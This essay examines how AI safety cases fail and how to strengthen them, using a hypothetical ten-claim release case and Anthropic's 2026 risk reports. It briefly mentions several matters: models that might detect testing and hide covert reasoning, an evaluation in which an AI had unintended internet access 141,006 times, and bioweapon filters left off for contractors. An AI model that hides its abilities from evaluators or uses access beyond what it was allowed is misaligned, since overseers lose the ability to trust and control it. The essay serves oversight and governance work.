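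Anthropic, which rates risks in words rather than numbers, has made a similar adjustment. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against its intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents had made it less certain.

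Barrett and colleagues found that high confidence is difficult to reach even for part of a safety case. The fragment they examined had seven independent components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence about uncertain future events.

### Ten claims and one evaluation

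The calculation by Barrett and colleagues assumes that the components are independent, but in practice one test often supports several claims. Suppose a company makes three arguments for releasing an AI model: the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, attackers cannot get serious help from it, and the company can respond in time if something goes wrong. The company says the release is safe if the third argument and at least one of the first two hold.

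Four of the ten supporting claims rest on one evaluation, a set of 200 hacking exercises of which the model solved three. The company later discovers that a wrong setting ended every attempt after two minutes, so the low score shows very little about what the model can do.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is unable | 1. It cannot find new flaws in software | hacking exercises | loses support |
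| | 2. It cannot exploit known flaws | hacking exercises | loses support |
| | 3. It cannot take over a company's network | hacking exercises | loses support |
| | 4. Extra training by customers adds little | training experiment | stands |
| Attackers get no help | 5. The filter covers every dangerous task the model can do | hacking exercises | loses support |
| | 6. The filter blocks nearly all requests for those tasks | trial attacks on the filter | stands |
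| | 7. Thieves cannot copy the model | security audit | stands |
| Company can respond | 8. Staff hear of misuse within a day | reporting drill | stands |
| | 9. Staff can block an account within an hour | account drill | stands |
| | 10. Staff can withdraw the model within a day | shutdown drill | stands |

Six of the ten claims still hold, but the case for release fails because its first argument needed claims 1 to 3 and its second needed claim 5. The company had also used the exercises to decide which tasks were dangerous enough to filter, so the filter may miss tasks that the model can in fact do.

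The two arguments relied on the same evaluation, so they were less separate than they had looked. If each had an independent 10% chance of losing its support, both would fail only 1% of the time. But if there is an 8% chance that the shared evaluation is invalid, both fail at least 8% of the time. The model may still be harmless, but the company no longer has good evidence that it is. Testing the filter against every kind of cyberattack, whether or not the model seemed capable of it, would have kept the second argument independent of the exercises.

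Actual safety cases have shared premises too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses Anthropic's August claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence for it, because a model with such abilities might recognise that it was being tested. He adds that Anthropic once ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and found out only from a later review.

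### Named assumptions with owners and expiry dates

The Next Web reported a failure at Anthropic that involved an assumption nobody had checked. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught.

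Anthropic later used an AI model to search the exchanges, and staff read the most suspicious ones that were not deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report had not considered these platforms, so it in effect assumed that the filters covered every important route to the models.

A safety case can list such assumptions and name a person responsible for each. The person responsible for this one could have listed every route to the models and sent a forbidden test request through each once a month. That would probably have exposed the gap within weeks instead of eleven months, if that person had known about the contractors' platforms.

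Evidence in a safety case also needs a date or condition after which it no longer counts. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A developer could decide in advance that a test stops counting as evidence that a model lacks a capability once the model scores above, say, 80%.

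The wording of the main claims should also stay fixed so that readers can compare one report with the next. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" those trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be reasonable, but a report should show the result under both wordings.

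### Recorded defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a method for writing safety cases. The people writing the case make the reasoning as close to deductive as they can, search systematically for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and record each one with their answer. In the ten-claim case, a defeater might be "the attempts may have ended too early", and someone would have to check the logs before the company could rely on the score. The ruptured duct on a second Nimrod would have been an obvious defeater to record in the Nimrod safety case.

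*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple way to measure progress by counting how many of the known defeaters have been resolved. If nine out of ten are resolved, the count does not show whether the tenth is trivial or fatal, or how many more nobody has thought of. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

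Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders explicitly tasked with finding flaws also look for defeaters. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Looking for defeaters partly answers his objection, because it involves collecting evidence against the conclusion.

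### Independent evidence, rechecking and correction

METR's review of the survey shows what an outsider can contribute, but METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report. The model criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and Anthropic published the criticism. As with AI reviews of proofs, the model's objections deserve more weight than its approval, especially since the report covered Mythos 5 itself and closely related models.

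Independent evidence requires a different source as well as a different reader. In the ten-claim case, five outside experts could all have relied on the same invalid score to approve claims 1, 2, 3 and 5.

When a premise changes, someone has to recheck every claim that uses it. If the safety case records which evidence supports which claim, as the ten-claim table does, finding those claims takes minutes. Outside reviewers also need to look again. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinion.

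Corrections should be public, because other people may be relying on the old version. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) begins with a dated list of changes. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. In August it corrected its February report, changing the rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" because filters were missing.

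### What current frameworks require

Barrett and colleagues note that car and aircraft makers have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk requires, whereas developers of the most capable AI systems have to decide this themselves. Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report every three to six months. A trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside review of a report, but it had not done so for the August report.

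The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further, though signing it is voluntary. Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks of a model are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require a full safety case.

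| Failure | Safeguard | Current requirements |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption stops being true | named assumptions with owners and expiry dates | EU code: describe when the justification would fail; Anthropic: regular new reports |
| Authors overlook or dismiss a doubt | recorded defeaters | none in these frameworks; Assurance 2.0 is voluntary |
| Several claims rest on one test | independent evidence | EU code: outside evaluators, with exceptions; Anthropic: outside review if its trust demands it |
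| A shared premise fails | rechecking every claim that uses it | EU code: update the report if its justification is seriously undermined |
| People rely on an outdated version | public correction | EU code: updates go to the AI Office, with only limited publication |

None of these frameworks explicitly requires a developer to record which claims rely on the same evidence. A company could therefore meet the EU's duty to update its report by replacing the claim it knows to be wrong, yet miss others that depended on the same test.
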